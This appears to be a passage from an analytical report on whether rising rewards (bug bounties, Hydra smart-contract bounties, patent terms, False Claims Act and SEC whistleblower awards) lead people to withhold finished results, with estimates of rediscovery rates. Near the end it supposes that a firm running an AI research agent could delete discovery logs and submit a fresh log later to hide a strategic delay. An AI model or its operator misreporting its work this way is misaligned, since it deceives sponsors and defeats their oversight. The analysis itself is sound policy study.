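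Higher bounties had little effect on the total number of flaws reported, but they seem to have greatly increased the number of the most valuable ones, Tier 0. The Tier 0 estimate is based on very few reports, so its uncertainty interval is very wide. Researchers who had taken part before July 2024 contributed much of the increase in Tier 0 flaws. The number of newcomers per month hardly changed, but a small group of them was unusually productive.

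Wang and colleagues do not test whether researchers had been withholding any of these flaws, and their results are ambiguous. The clearest effect is a sudden jump in Tier 0 reports, which would occur if researchers released flaws they had saved up. But such a release should have made the first month stand out, and Tier 0 reports rose by an average of 3.0 a month over the whole period after the change, slightly more than the estimated initial jump of 2.3. This comparison is only weak evidence against hoarding, because for exceptionally good reports the jump is larger than the average rise.

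Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell from about 29 to 14 percent of all reports, which works out to a drop from roughly ten reports a month to seven. This decline is more telling, since it would be expected if researchers moved their working hours to better-paid targets. However, Google labelled the categories in its reward tables differently before and after July 2024, so some of the shift between tiers could come from how reviewers classified flaws.

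Researchers also had little reason to save flaws in the hope of a tripling, since rewards had barely changed for eleven years and Wang and colleagues mention no advance notice of the July increase. The study therefore cannot show what researchers would do if they knew in advance when rewards would rise. It also reasonably excludes reports from special grants and live events to isolate the effect of the increase, but saved-up flaws would be most likely to appear at a live event with a known date.

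Tier 0 reports seemed to be tapering off by late 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining flaws may have become harder to find. Reports would also decline if researchers ran out of saved flaws, but probably within weeks, because each extra month of withholding a flaw risks someone else reporting it first. By late 2025, AI tools and higher rewards at other companies had also changed the market, so the 2025 figures are hard to interpret.

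### Bounties that grow with the money at risk

A bounty can also rise without a planned schedule. A smart contract is a small program on a blockchain that can hold and pay out digital money. Its balance is often a direct measure of what a thief could take, so a sponsor can tie the bounty to the balance. In *Enter the Hydra*, Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues (2018) count it as an advantage that such bounties can adjust automatically to the value at risk.

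But an adjustable bounty can reward waiting. If the bounty is always a tenth of the balance, and deposits make the balance grow by 5 percent a week, the bounty also grows by 5 percent a week. A holder with a k of 2.1 percent should then wait for as long as that growth lasts. The amount an attacker could steal grows just as fast. The holder also runs the risk that depositors may withdraw their money and shrink the bounty, which couldn't happen with a fixed schedule.

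Breidenbach and colleagues examine another reason to withhold a harmless flaw, the hope of turning it into a theft. Their Hydra design runs several independently written versions of the same contract side by side. The contract proceeds only if all versions give the same answer. Otherwise it stops, pays a bounty to whoever caused the disagreement, and lets the owners recover their money. A thief therefore needs an input that makes every version fail in the same way.

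Someone who has found a flaw in one version can claim the bounty or keep quiet and look for a complete attack. Let m be the rate at which this person finds flaws, λ the rate at which honest researchers find and report them, and G the number of flaws found in at least one version for each flaw that breaks them all. The holder finds a complete attack at the rate m/G, so the chance of finding it before an honest researcher reports is m/(G·λ + m). Reporting is the better choice when

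bounty > balance/(1 + G·λ/m).

Breidenbach and colleagues use an older experiment with independently written programs to estimate an average G of 4,400 for three versions. If the holder works as fast as all the honest researchers together, a contract with $1 million needs a bounty of only about $227. But if the holder is a hundred times faster than the others, as an AI agent far ahead of the field would be, the bounty must be about $22,000. If one AI model wrote all three versions, they might share mistakes, which would lower G and raise the necessary bounty further.

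All of this assumes that a holder who waits can lose the bounty to somebody else, which may not be true on a public blockchain. A claim is visible there before it becomes final, and another user can get a later claim processed first by paying a higher fee, which is called front-running. The holder can therefore keep a flaw secret, watch for anyone else who tries to claim the bounty, and front-run them. Waiting then only delays the bounty, as if λ were zero.

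Sealed claims do not solve the problem. A researcher could submit an encrypted claim and reveal the flaw later, which prevents others from copying it. But the claim's arrival still warns a holder who already knows the flaw that someone else may have found it.

Breidenbach and colleagues therefore hide the claim itself. In their "submarine commitment", the researcher sends a deposit to an address that looks new and ordinary but is computed from the bounty contract, the researcher's own address and a secret key. Revealing the key later proves when the researcher made the claim and lets the contract collect the deposit. Someone who is withholding a bug and wants to jump ahead of a rival can no longer see the rival's claim, so they have to keep making claims, each with a deposit, in case there is one. For a $100,000 bounty over one week, with 25 minutes allowed between the hidden claim and its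 reveal, they calculate that a deposit of $278 makes pure front-running unprofitable.

They proved this in a mathematical model and put a Hydra contract with a $3,000 bounty on the Ethereum blockchain. They do not document anyone withholding a flaw in this way. Still, their argument applies to any rising reward with public claims. Competition speeds up reports only if someone holding back a result cannot see a rival's claim coming and get their own in first.

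### When the sponsor makes researchers wait

Submission limits, rather than the hope of a higher bounty, cause some delays. In June 2026 Apple limited how many new flaw reports each researcher can have open at once, because people were flooding it with false reports written by AI. A researcher who reaches the limit has to wait 30 days, but can ask for a higher limit.

Bynario told the Financial Times that the limit had held up its reports of dozens of flaws. One of them allowed an attacker to take full control of a Mac and, according to TechSpot, was worth up to $200,000 on the black market. TechSpot writes that the limit initially blocked five reports, but according to the Chinese news story *因AI生成大量低质漏洞报告，苹果限制安全研究人员漏洞提交数量* (IT之家, 2026), five reports went through before the system refused the rest. Apple has since contacted the firm and is reviewing its findings.

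Bynario wanted to report, so this was not withholding. But a limit on reports can create a stock of finished results just as large as a contest can. At five reports a month, a firm with 50 flaws would need ten months to report them all. It would have to choose which to send first, and if Apple raised a reward in the meantime, some of the remaining flaws would earn more even though no one had planned it. Apple could not tell from the dates alone whether such a firm had delayed its reports to earn more.

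## How often someone else finds the same flaw

The timing rule needs a value for λ, and the examples so far have assumed one, usually 2 percent a week. No one has directly measured λ under a rising reward. The closest substitute is the rate of rediscovery, which is how often someone independently finds a flaw that someone else already knows about. If rediscovery is rare, a researcher can withhold a flaw for years with little risk of losing the reward.

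The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that software contains so many flaws that two people searching at random will seldom find the same one. Ozment, who had just proposed the bug auction, disagreed and looked for flaws that more than one person had found independently.

### What the studies counted

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) uses Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which sometimes credit more than one person for reporting a flaw. These people may have worked together, so Ozment checked what they had published and emailed most of them to ask. Fourteen of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited anyone, or 7.7 percent, had been found independently by at least two people. *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security* (Ozment, 2007) gives the dates of the first two reports for five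 of the 14, which came between about a week and about two years apart.

This method counts a second finder only if they report the flaw before the vendor releases a fix. After that, finders have little reason to report it. Vendors also don't always record duplicates, so 7.7 percent is probably too low.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, made the same kind of count on a larger scale. They searched the records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL for serious flaws reported by at least two separate parties, one of which could be the vendor's own staff. They found duplicates for 340 of 2,679 flaws, or 12.7 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14.0 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. It was only 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, but that is two flaws out of 57, and OpenSSL's records are incomplete.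 For example, the records list only one finder for Heartbleed, a flaw that two groups discovered within days of each other.

These lower figures come from an October 2017 revision and replace the rate of 15 to 20 percent a year that Herr and colleagues gave in the July version. Some of the Chrome duplicates were the same person reporting twice, or Google's automatic testing system reporting its own discovery again, so the researchers checked the records by hand and removed these duplicates.

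*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, used the records of a private group that looks for flaws and develops exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The finders mostly kept these flaws secret, though for use or sale rather than in the hope of a growing bounty. Outsiders eventually found and disclosed about 40 percent of the flaws. They disclosed 5.76 percent of the stockpile in the median year and 0.87 percent in the median 90 days.

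### Why 5.76 percent is probably too low

The 5.76 percent figure does not fit well with another result in the same report. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average, assuming a constant risk of disclosure. That works out to a risk of about 13.5 percent a year. If the risk were 5.76 percent a year, the average exploit would last about 17 years.

Part of the discrepancy arises because the yearly figure is a median. Ablon and Bogart divided the 14 years into intervals, calculated the share of the stockpile that outsiders disclosed in each, and took the middle value, which a few unusually high values hardly affect. For 30-day intervals the median was zero, though a flaw can still be disclosed within a month. The samples also differ, because the survival estimate leaves out flaws of unknown status and those that vanished when the vendor rewrote the code, while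 the yearly figure includes them in the stockpile. The survival estimate is the better guide for someone deciding how long to wait.

It is also close to the 12.7 percent that Herr and colleagues found, so the two studies' results for a whole year differ less than their headline figures do. Their results for the first few months are still far apart. Even the survival estimate implies that others disclose only 3.5 percent of flaws within 90 days, while Herr and colleagues found duplicates for 9.5 percent of Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of Android flaws within three months.

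Some of this gap is to be expected, because the private group chose flaws that were useful for attacks, and its skilled researchers may have found flaws that few others could. Herr and colleagues counted any serious flaw, whoever reported it. In the figures they obtained from the bounty company Bugcrowd, duplicates were also less common among the most severe flaws, at 16.9 percent, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 percent in the next two severity categories. The flaws that earn the most may therefore be the least likely to be found by someone else, which would make them the safest to withhold.

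### Weekly rates

If the chance of a rediscovery within w weeks is p, and the risk is constant, then

λ = −ln(1 − p)/w.

The table applies this to the main estimates. The last column gives the planned wait for the earlier $10,000 bounty, with the same weekly growth and discount rate.

| Estimate | Chance of rediscovery | λ per week | Planned wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median year | 5.76% in a year | 0.11% | 458 weeks |
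| Ablon and Bogart, survival estimate | 13.5% in a year | 0.28% | 255 weeks |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% in a year | 0.26% | 268 weeks |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% in a year | 0.47% | 164 weeks |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome, first month | 6.9% in a month | 1.6% | 47 weeks |
| Herr and colleagues, Android, first month | 13.9% in a month | 3.4% | 18 weeks |

Based on the yearly figures, a holder gains by waiting whenever the reward grows faster than about 6 to 25 percent a year plus the discount rate. The earlier range of 15 to 20 percent, since corrected, would give a λ of 0.31 to 0.43 percent a week, so the correction changes little. At the overall rate of 12.7 percent, withholding becomes worthwhile once a $10,000 bounty grows by more than about $36 a week, and few sponsors would bother with a reward that rises more slowly than that.

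The first-month figures are several times higher because more than 60 percent of the duplicates for Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first report, probably because vendors repaired many flaws soon afterwards. A flaw repaired in week five, before anyone else reports it, counts as one that nobody else found all year, which makes the yearly rate too low. Nobody repairs a withheld flaw that the vendor doesn't know about, so rivals can keep finding it.

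Some flaws are also much easier to find than others, and the easy ones are soon reported by a second person. If nobody else has found a flaw in the first month, it is probably one of the harder ones, and its holder can be more patient. Herr and colleagues did not examine how the time to repair affected their results, so it is unclear how much each explanation contributes. λ could therefore be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 3 percent a week, which is far too wide a range for a sponsor to set a safe rate of growth.

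### Finders who report nothing

On the blog hboeck, Hanno Böck objects that the RAND data cannot show how many of the flaws outsiders had found, since that would require knowing about every secret flaw that anybody holds. Criminals and intelligence agencies rarely announce what they find. This is a good objection to using 5.76 percent to measure how safe it is to leave a flaw unrepaired. The objection matters less for λ, which counts only the rivals who report.

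The measured rates may still overstate λ under a rising reward. They come from people who reported flaws to vendors and had no scheduled reward increase to wait for. If the reward had been growing, the same people might have found the same flaws just as often but reported them much later. In the earlier two-agent calculation, each agent found the method at a rate of 2 percent a week, but neither would report before week 12.

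Other effects work in the opposite direction. A growing reward attracts more searchers, which should raise λ. A holder can also lose a flaw that nobody else has found if the vendor happens to rewrite the code around it. One team told Ablon and Bogart that it preferred its flaws to become unusable this way after 18 months, so that it could sell its customers new ones, but someone waiting for a bounty would lose the payment.

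### Many people with the same AI tools

All of these studies predate the AI tools that researchers now use to find flaws. If many people use the same model on the same program, they may well find the same flaws. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), complained in May 2026 that duplicate reports of this kind had made the project's security mailing list almost unmanageable. He also warned that when someone finds a bug with AI tools, other people have probably found it too, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

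Other maintainers of open-source programs have also received duplicate reports. Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, wrote that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw within the embargo period, when everyone involved keeps a reported flaw secret while the maintainers repair it. A kernel developer writing on the oss-sec mailing list had seen duplicates too.

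Few figures exist, but *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) estimates that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a program for sharing files between computers, are reported more than once. Converting that to a weekly rate, λ, requires the time between the first report and the repair, which the paper does not give. If it were 90 days, λ would be about 3.2 percent a week, and if it were 30 days, about 9.5 percent. Both are far above the rates implied by the yearly figures from 2017.

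Bagnall's estimate doesn't show that the 12.7 percent rate has tripled. It is one developer's impression and covers valid security bugs of every severity, while Herr and colleagues counted mostly high and critical ones. Bugcrowd already had duplicates for more than a quarter of its medium-severity flaws in 2017. More people searching would also produce more duplicates, even if their tools had nothing in common.

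A researcher in Openwall's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), part of the same discussion, questioned whether duplicates are a problem, having sent about a dozen flaws to one major project without hearing that any was a duplicate. Another participant pointed out in a reply, also on Openwall (2026), that many projects now discard AI-generated reports without answering, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence that a flaw was new. Maintainers are better placed to judge how common duplicates are, since they see every researcher's reports.

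The message that began the discussion, quoted in another post on Openwall (2026), also raises the worry that companies that run language models may train them on users' prompts and results. A flaw that one user finds could then become easier for the next user to find. This is speculation, but if it is true, the search itself would raise λ, even if the holder told nobody about the result.

An average rate across all flaws is therefore a poor guide for a holder using an AI tool. Someone who found a flaw with a model that anyone can rent should expect others to find it too, especially in the weeks after the model's release, when many people try it on the same programs. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) gives a small example of crowding around a popular target. Two teams broke into the AI coding assistant Claude Code, and both used flaws that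 the organisers already knew about. An agent running on a private model may face rates closer to the old ones until a comparable model becomes public.

Even the higher rates would not stop withholding in the weekly bounty. At a λ of 3.2 percent a week, the holder plans to wait about 21 weeks. For the holder to report immediately, λ would have to be almost 10 percent a week, which fits Samba only if repairs take about a month.

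### Deadlines that start with the report

Security researchers' rules against delay apply to vendors. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives a vendor 90 days to repair a flaw under its *90+30 policy*. The team publishes the details 30 days after the repair if the vendor meets the deadline, and publishes them anyway if the vendor misses it. It may allow an extra 14 days when a repair is nearly ready, but it gives only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

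Google Project Zero (2019) writes that attackers find or acquire many of the same flaws its researchers do. This is the reason for the deadline, since repairs would not be urgent if only the finder and the vendor knew about a flaw. Before the team existed, its researchers let vendors set the timetable, and many repairs took over six months. By July 2025, after a decade of deadlines, vendors had repaired 95.5 percent of the team's flaws on time.

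The 90-day deadline starts when the team notifies the vendor, so it doesn't limit how long a finder can keep a flaw before reporting it. If a finder waits 37.6 weeks, as in the original bounty example, and the vendor then takes the full 90 days, users are exposed for about 50 weeks after the discovery. Cutting the deadline to 45 days, which Ozment describes as the policy of the coordinating centre CERT/CC in 2005, would shorten that by about six weeks, while reporting the flaw immediately would shorten it by almost 38.

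AI tools may also change what happens after a report. Jeremy Stanley, a participant in the Openwall discussion, was tempted to stop using embargoes for flaws found with language models because he assumed others could easily find them. Embargoes were already fragile. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) describes several that failed because one vendor released its repair before the others were ready. Bagnall still sees a case for coordinating repairs, because a language model can also help an attacker work out the flaw from the repair. Faster public repairs would make waiting riskier for contest entrants, whose attacks must work on updated products, but not for people waiting to claim a bounty, who lose it as soon as a rival reports the flaw.

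A newer part of Google's policy could affect finders more directly. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero publishes a notice within about a week of each report, giving the vendor, product and deadline but no technical details. The notice is meant to alert companies that build the faulty code into their own products. Anyone withholding a flaw in the same product can also learn from it that a capable team is searching there, which is a good reason to report soon.

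The trial was still running in November 2026. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 14 flaws in Apple's image-processing code that the team reported on 25 August 2026. It gives no discovery dates, so an outsider cannot tell whether the team found them all that week or over several months. There is no sign that Project Zero held them back for gain, but a researcher who had saved up 14 flaws for a higher bounty could produce the same entries.

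## Patent and whistleblower laws that make late filing costly

Repair deadlines give the finder of a software flaw no reason to hurry. Similarly, an inventor may earn more by getting a patent late, and an employee who knows about a fraud may earn a larger reward once the fraud has grown. The United States has changed its rules in both of these older fields to make waiting less profitable.

### Filing now or keeping the invention secret

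A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time, in exchange for publishing how it works. The inventor can instead keep the invention secret, which has no time limit and works better for a process hidden inside a factory than for a product that customers can take apart. But secrecy gives no protection against someone who independently makes the same invention and may even patent it. The choice therefore depends partly on λ, the rival-report rate, as it does for the holder of a bounty solution. Inventors cannot easily rely on secrecy first and patent later, because US law gives them a year to apply once they publish an invention or start selling it.

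Until 1995 an inventor could also apply for a patent and then delay its grant. A US patent lasted 17 years from the day the patent office granted it, and the application stayed secret until then. Applicants could prolong the examination with continuations, which are follow-up applications that keep the original filing date. Lemley and Moore, in *Ending Abuse of Patent Continuations*, describe how some applicants delayed a patent to surprise a mature industry, a practice called submarine patenting. For applications filed since 8 June 1995, the patent expires 20 years after the first application in the chain, no matter when the office grants it.

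Suppose an inventor applies in year 0 for a patent on a device that nobody will use until year 10. From year 10, a patent would bring in $1 million a year in licence fees. The table shows the total income, without discounting.

| Year of grant | Term of 17 years from grant | Term of 20 years from filing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 million | $10 million |
| 10 | $17 million | $10 million |
| 15 | $17 million | $5 million |

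Under the old rule, the applicant could move the 17 years to the period when the patent was worth most. The new rule fixes the expiry date, so delay no longer postpones expiry and may lose early income. But this applicant still loses nothing by delaying until year 10, and could gain by surprising companies that use the technology, because a company that has already built its products around it will pay more to keep using it than one that can still choose something else. A 1999 law reduced the advantage of surprise by requiring the patent office to publish most applications after 18 months.

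### The Lemelson patents

*Federal Court Fires a Torpedo at "Submarine" Patent Practice* (Cook, 2006) calls the American inventor Jerome Lemelson's patents the "quintessential examples" of submarine patents. Lemelson applied for patents on ways of inspecting objects and recording images in 1954 and 1956. He added new material in 1963 and 1972, and based another sixteen applications on it between 1977 and 1993. In 1998 the foundation that held his patents began writing to customers of Symbol Technologies, a bar-code scanner maker, telling them that they were infringing.

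Symbol and other manufacturers challenged 14 Lemelson patents that had taken between 18 and 39 years to issue. In *Symbol Technologies, Inc. v. Lemelson Medical, Education & Research Foundation, LP* (2005), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, upheld a ruling that the patents were unenforceable. The foundation blamed the patent office for some of the delay. The manufacturers had not proved that Lemelson stalled on purpose, but the courts did not require that proof. It was enough that the delay was unreasonable and unexplained, and that other companies had developed the technology in the meantime.

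A rule that needs no evidence of motive would be useful against withheld research, because motives are hard to prove. But the lawsuit in this case took about six years, even though the judges had a complete set of dates from the patent office. The Federal Circuit also told courts to use the doctrine only in egregious cases. Applicants often have good reasons to refile, such as new evidence or an examiner's demand that they split an application in two. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in the 1920s to delays of eight years and nine and a half years, so someone who delayed for two or three years probably faced little risk.

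### How applicants responded to the new term

The June 1995 change affected every applicant automatically, so it is a much better test of whether people delay for gain. Graham and Mowrey (2004), in *Submarines in software*, found that the use of continuations grew steadily from 1987 until 1995 and then fell. Lemus and Marshall (2018), in *When the Clock Starts Ticking*, examined this reversal using data on all US patent applications filed between 1991 and 1998 that were eventually granted.

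Congress had approved the change six months before it took effect, and applications filed in those six months got whichever term was longer. Applicants rushed to file in time, and the patent office received about 28,000 more applications that fiscal year than it had planned for. Those filed just before the deadline took almost 50 percent longer than usual to examine, which suggests that applicants hurried to file the inventions they expected to keep in examination longest.

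Lemus and Marshall left out applications from December 1994 to September 1995 so that this rush would not distort the results. They compared the remaining applications from 1994 to 1996 before and after the change, controlling for industry, applicant size and the existing trend.

| Measure | Large applicants | Small applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first filing to grant | −4% (44 days) | no clear change |
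| Number of continuations | −48% | −28% |
| Earlier applications abandoned after approval | −35% | no clear change |

The last row is the closest to withholding. An applicant who abandons an application the examiner has already approved, then files a continuation, is delaying a patent they could have had. Only about 2 percent of the patents in the data had such a history, so submarine patents were never common. Lemus and Marshall report a larger fall in the computer and communications industry, but they give it as 43 percent in one place and 65 percent in another.

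Together, the results suggest that a minority of applicants delayed for gain and that many of them stopped when the gain disappeared. The drop in continuations alone would be weaker evidence, because continuations can have other purposes. A change in the patent office's own behaviour in 1995 seems unlikely to explain the results, because a hiring limit kept it from adding examiners and the number of applications it approved did not jump.

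Righi and colleagues, in *Continuing patent applications at the USPTO*, find that continuations have risen steadily since the reforms. Applicants now tend to accept the first patent and keep a related application open so they can adjust what it covers as the market develops. This is better for the public than a submarine patent because the invention is no longer secret, but applicants still gain by leaving the related application unfinished.

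### The race to the patent office

The 20-year patent term starts at filing, so it gives inventors no reason to apply sooner and may even encourage them to wait. If the inventor in the example could safely keep the device secret until year 10 and apply then, the patent would cover almost 20 profitable years instead of ten. Lemus and Marshall measured only what happened after filing, so they could not detect this kind of delay.

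The main reason not to delay filing a patent is that a rival may file first, and a change in March 2013 made that risk greater. Until then, the United States gave a patent to the first person to make an invention. Suppose Ana makes an invention in 2010 and tells nobody, and Ben independently makes it and files in 2011. Ana could apply in 2012 and still win by proving her earlier date with notebooks and witnesses, unless Ben showed that she had suppressed or concealed the invention. Under the rule for applications filed since March 2013, Ben would win because he filed first. A rival's filing now almost always ends the wait, whereas before it did so only if the earlier inventor could not win the dispute over dates.

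The older rule punished long secrecy, but applying it meant establishing what Ana knew in 2010 and what she had done since. The new rule only requires comparing two filing dates. Disputes over who invented first were rare even before 2013, so the rule change probably affected filing delays less than the new patent term did.

Publication after 18 months also matters to inventors who are still waiting to file, because a newly published application on a neighbouring problem is a warning that a rival is close. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018), in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*, expect inventors who can read about pending applications to file fewer duplicates.

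### Rewards that grow with the fraud

The False Claims Act allows a private person to sue, on the US government's behalf, a company that has defrauded it. Congress passed the act in 1863, during the Civil War, when suppliers were cheating the army, and strengthened it in 1986. A company found liable pays three times what the government lost, plus fines. The whistleblower can receive 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the Justice Department joins the case, and up to 30 percent otherwise (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010, *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*).

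Suppose a company overcharges the government by $1 million a month, and an employee who reports it can expect a 20 percent share. Each month of silence then adds

$1 million × 3 × 20% = $600,000

to the award. The award is a linear rising reward that started from zero when the fraud began, so the timing rule gives a target date of 1/k after the beginning of the fraud, whenever the employee found out about it. If k is 2.5 percent a month, including a 2 percent chance that somebody else exposes the fraud, the target is month 40. An employee who discovers the fraud after six months could claim $3.6 million immediately, but would do better on average to hold out for $24 million. There is about a 49 percent chance that someone else would expose the fraud first.

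Congress could not shorten this wait by reducing the whistleblower's share, because that would shrink the current award and its growth in the same proportion. If reporting is costly, a smaller share makes the wait longer. An employee who expects to lose $3 million in future pay by reporting waits an extra five months at a 20 percent share, or an extra 6.7 months at 15 percent, for the same reason that an agent delays when it still has to pay for its search. The limitation period limits how large the award can grow. The government can recover only losses from the past six to ten years, depending on when officials learned of the fraud, so each new month of fraud eventually replaces an old one in the total.

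In *Whistle Blowing*, Depoorter and De Mot (2006) conclude from a formal model of the act that when the reward depends on the amount recovered, whistleblowers have an incentive to let a fraud continue past the point where society would want it stopped.

### The first whistleblower to file

The act makes waiting risky. Under its first-to-file bar, only the first whistleblower to report a particular fraud can pursue the claim or share in the recovery, according to the law firm Mark A. Strauss Law. A claim may also fail if the facts become public before the whistleblower files. In practice, the first-to-file bar can be less strict. Kesselheim and colleagues write that the first to file becomes the lead whistleblower, but others with useful evidence may be included and receive part of the award.

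Whistleblowers file their complaints under seal, so colleagues who know about the same fraud may not learn of the filing for years. Among the people Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed about 17 pharmaceutical cases, the time from filing to the end of the case averaged 4.9 years. An employee who is waiting for the award to grow may have lost it long ago to someone who filed first. The seal works like the hidden bounty claims that Breidenbach and colleagues describe.

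Depoorter and De Mot doubt that the race solves the problem, because whistleblowers face stigma and may have trouble finding another job. These risks keep potential rivals quiet, which lowers λ for everyone. The pharmaceutical cases support the premise that whistleblowers suffer for reporting. Of the 22 company insiders interviewed, 18 said their employer had pressured them after they complained, and only two still worked in the industry after the settlement. But the 17 cases had 42 whistleblowers, or about two and a half per case, so rivals did exist, at least in some of the largest frauds.

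### Would people really wait?

Carson, Verdu and Wokutch (2008), in *Whistle-Blowing for Profit*, defend the False Claims Act against the charge that it encourages delay. They think few people would wait for a fraud to grow, and that anyone mercenary enough to do so would probably have said nothing without the reward, which would be worse than reporting late. Judges can reduce the award of someone who behaved badly, and lawyers in these cases attribute the long delays to assembling complicated evidence and protecting their clients from retaliation.

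The point about mercenary employees supports offering a reward, but not letting it grow with the fraud. Carson and colleagues seem to accept this, since they propose capping awards at about $1 million to $2 million. In the example, the reward reaches a $1.5 million cap after two and a half months, and an employee who discovers the fraud after that gains nothing by waiting. But a cap may also discourage reports. The whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical cases received a median of $3 million after fees and taxes, and most still thought their payment was small for the time and damage involved.

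Carson and colleagues also argue that delay costs the government only money, which it can recover later. With triple damages, the government in the example would even gain money, if it won and the company could pay. But some frauds do other harm. One of the drug companies in the study by Kesselheim and colleagues had allegedly suppressed data on a dangerous side effect, and no later payment makes up for that. A research sponsor is worse off than the government, since a late result costs the sponsor more money and brings no damages.

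Carson and colleagues list delayed whistleblowing as "insignificant" in their comparison of the act's costs and benefits. This is their judgement, because they had no data on how long whistleblowers had known about a fraud before filing.

Kesselheim and colleagues offer more relevant evidence, although they did not measure the wait either. All 26 whistleblowers they interviewed denied that the money had motivated them. Eighteen of the 22 insiders had first tried to fix the problem within the company, and only six of the 26 had set out to use the False Claims Act. People who have received millions of dollars have a reason to play down the money, but their accounts make it plausible that most of the delay had other causes. Sixteen of the insiders noticed the fraud after starting a new job or getting a promotion. If it had already been going on for years, waiting another month would have increased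 the award by only a small proportion, so the timing rule would have favored reporting at once.

Experiments give more support to the worry about delay. *Study says financial awards can actually discourage whistleblowers from reporting fraud* (2017) describes how Berger, Perreault and Wainberg asked participants to judge how likely an employee was to report a superior's fraud. Some reward programmes pay nothing below a minimum, such as $1 million in recoveries at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. When the fraud in the story was below the minimum, participants thought the employee was less likely to report it promptly. They also thought a minimum made the employee more likely to wait for the fraud to grow. Rewards did increase the expected rate of reporting when the employee qualified for one, according to ASIS's *Whistleblowing* (2018), which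 says the participants were 166 graduate accounting students.

Scheetz and Wall (2019), in *Making Crime Pay*, combined two experiments with interviews and similarly concluded that managers might delay reporting a fraud while it was too small to earn an award. The accountants in the study were more inclined to see whether reporting inside the company worked. A minimum makes the reward jump suddenly, like the prize at a hacking contest, so it makes sense that the effect would appear there. But students and managers responding to a story risk nothing. The experiments show that people understand the incentive, but not how many would act on it during a real fraud.

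### Cutting the award for delay

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, and it can choose a lower percentage for someone who delayed unreasonably. It explained why in a November 2015 order about a former investment firm employee who had waited until after leaving to come forward. The SEC wrote that early detection would suffer if whistleblowers could delay and earn more through the "continued accrual of wrongful profits". The employee still received more than $325,000 (SEC, 2015).

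In a later case, the SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2020), the whistleblower had known about the misconduct for 45 months before reporting it. The violations continued during that time, which increased the penalties and therefore the sum on which the SEC based the award. The whistleblower replied that some of the delay came before the reward programme existed, that gathering evidence took time, and that reporting meant risking retaliation. The SEC pointed out that 32 of the 45 months fell after the programme began, that whistleblowers can report anonymously, and that this one had waited another seven months after resigning. Still, it gave some credit for the fear of retaliation and for late efforts to warn investors, and raised the award slightly above its staff's recommendation, to over $1.7 million.

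The published order redacts the percentages, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reduction in the award cancelled the gain from waiting. It may not have. If penalties grow in proportion to the length of a fraud, 10 percent after four years is worth a third more than 30 percent after one year. Because the lowest award percentage is a third of the highest, the SEC cannot fully offset a delay that more than triples the penalties. The effect of delay is now more predictable for smaller awards. Since 2020, whistleblowers whose maximum award is $5 million or less can normally expect the full 30 percent, but they lose that presumption if they delayed unreasonably. The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026) denied the presumption for this reason to a whistleblower who received about $1 million.

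These orders provide most of the available figures on how long whistleblowers wait. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Whistleblower Awarded More Than $2.1 Million* (2018) describes a penalty for a ten-month delay. Orrick's *SEC awards whistleblower $1.5 million after reducing amount for reporting delay* (2018) describes another whistleblower, who waited over a year and came forward only after learning that an investigation was under way. The National Law Review reports a wait of about a year and a half after an internal complaint, and Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Issues $400,000 Whistleblower Award* reports one of about four years.

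The SEC punished all of these delays, so they are weak evidence about the typical whistleblower. By 2015 it had reduced about 20 percent of its awards for delay, according to JD Supra's *Highlights of SEC's 2015 Annual Whistleblower Report*. The SEC can call a delay unreasonable without deciding what caused it, so this figure doesn't measure the share of people who waited for more money. It does show that long delays are common enough to matter, even in a programme that warns people about them.

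### Which rules could work for research rewards

Rules that depend only on filing dates are the easiest to apply to research rewards. Bounties already pay only the first person to report, and a sponsor can accept reports confidentially, as the courts do with False Claims Act complaints, so that someone holding a finished result cannot take silence to mean that no one else has reported it. Since the 1995 patent reform, a patent's term has run from its filing date, but inventors choose that date and can still wait before filing. A sponsor can instead count from the day it announces the problem, which the holder cannot change.

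Penalizing unreasonable delay with a smaller reward is harder, because someone has to establish when the holder knew. Whistleblowers can seldom hide this date completely, because they report events that happened at particular times and involved other people. To be believed, they also have to explain how they found out. A proof or a faster algorithm is just as convincing without an account of how it was found. A researcher who has had one for a year can claim to have found it yesterday, and a court might have only the researcher's own notes as evidence.

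An AI research agent would have fewer of the usual excuses for delay. It has no career to protect and may need only hours to check a result, so an unexplained gap of several months in its logs would look suspicious. But the firm that runs the agent usually keeps those logs and may also collect the reward. It could delete the record of the original discovery, give the agent the same problem again in week 37, and send the sponsor a genuine log of a solution found that week. A penalty based on logs would then fall mainly on firms that kept complete ones.

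## Finished results held back by scientists and AI laboratories

Scientists and AI companies sometimes hold back finished results even when the reward for reporting them isn't rising. Sponsors need to know how often this happens, because a report that arrives late under a rising reward might have been just as late under a fixed one.

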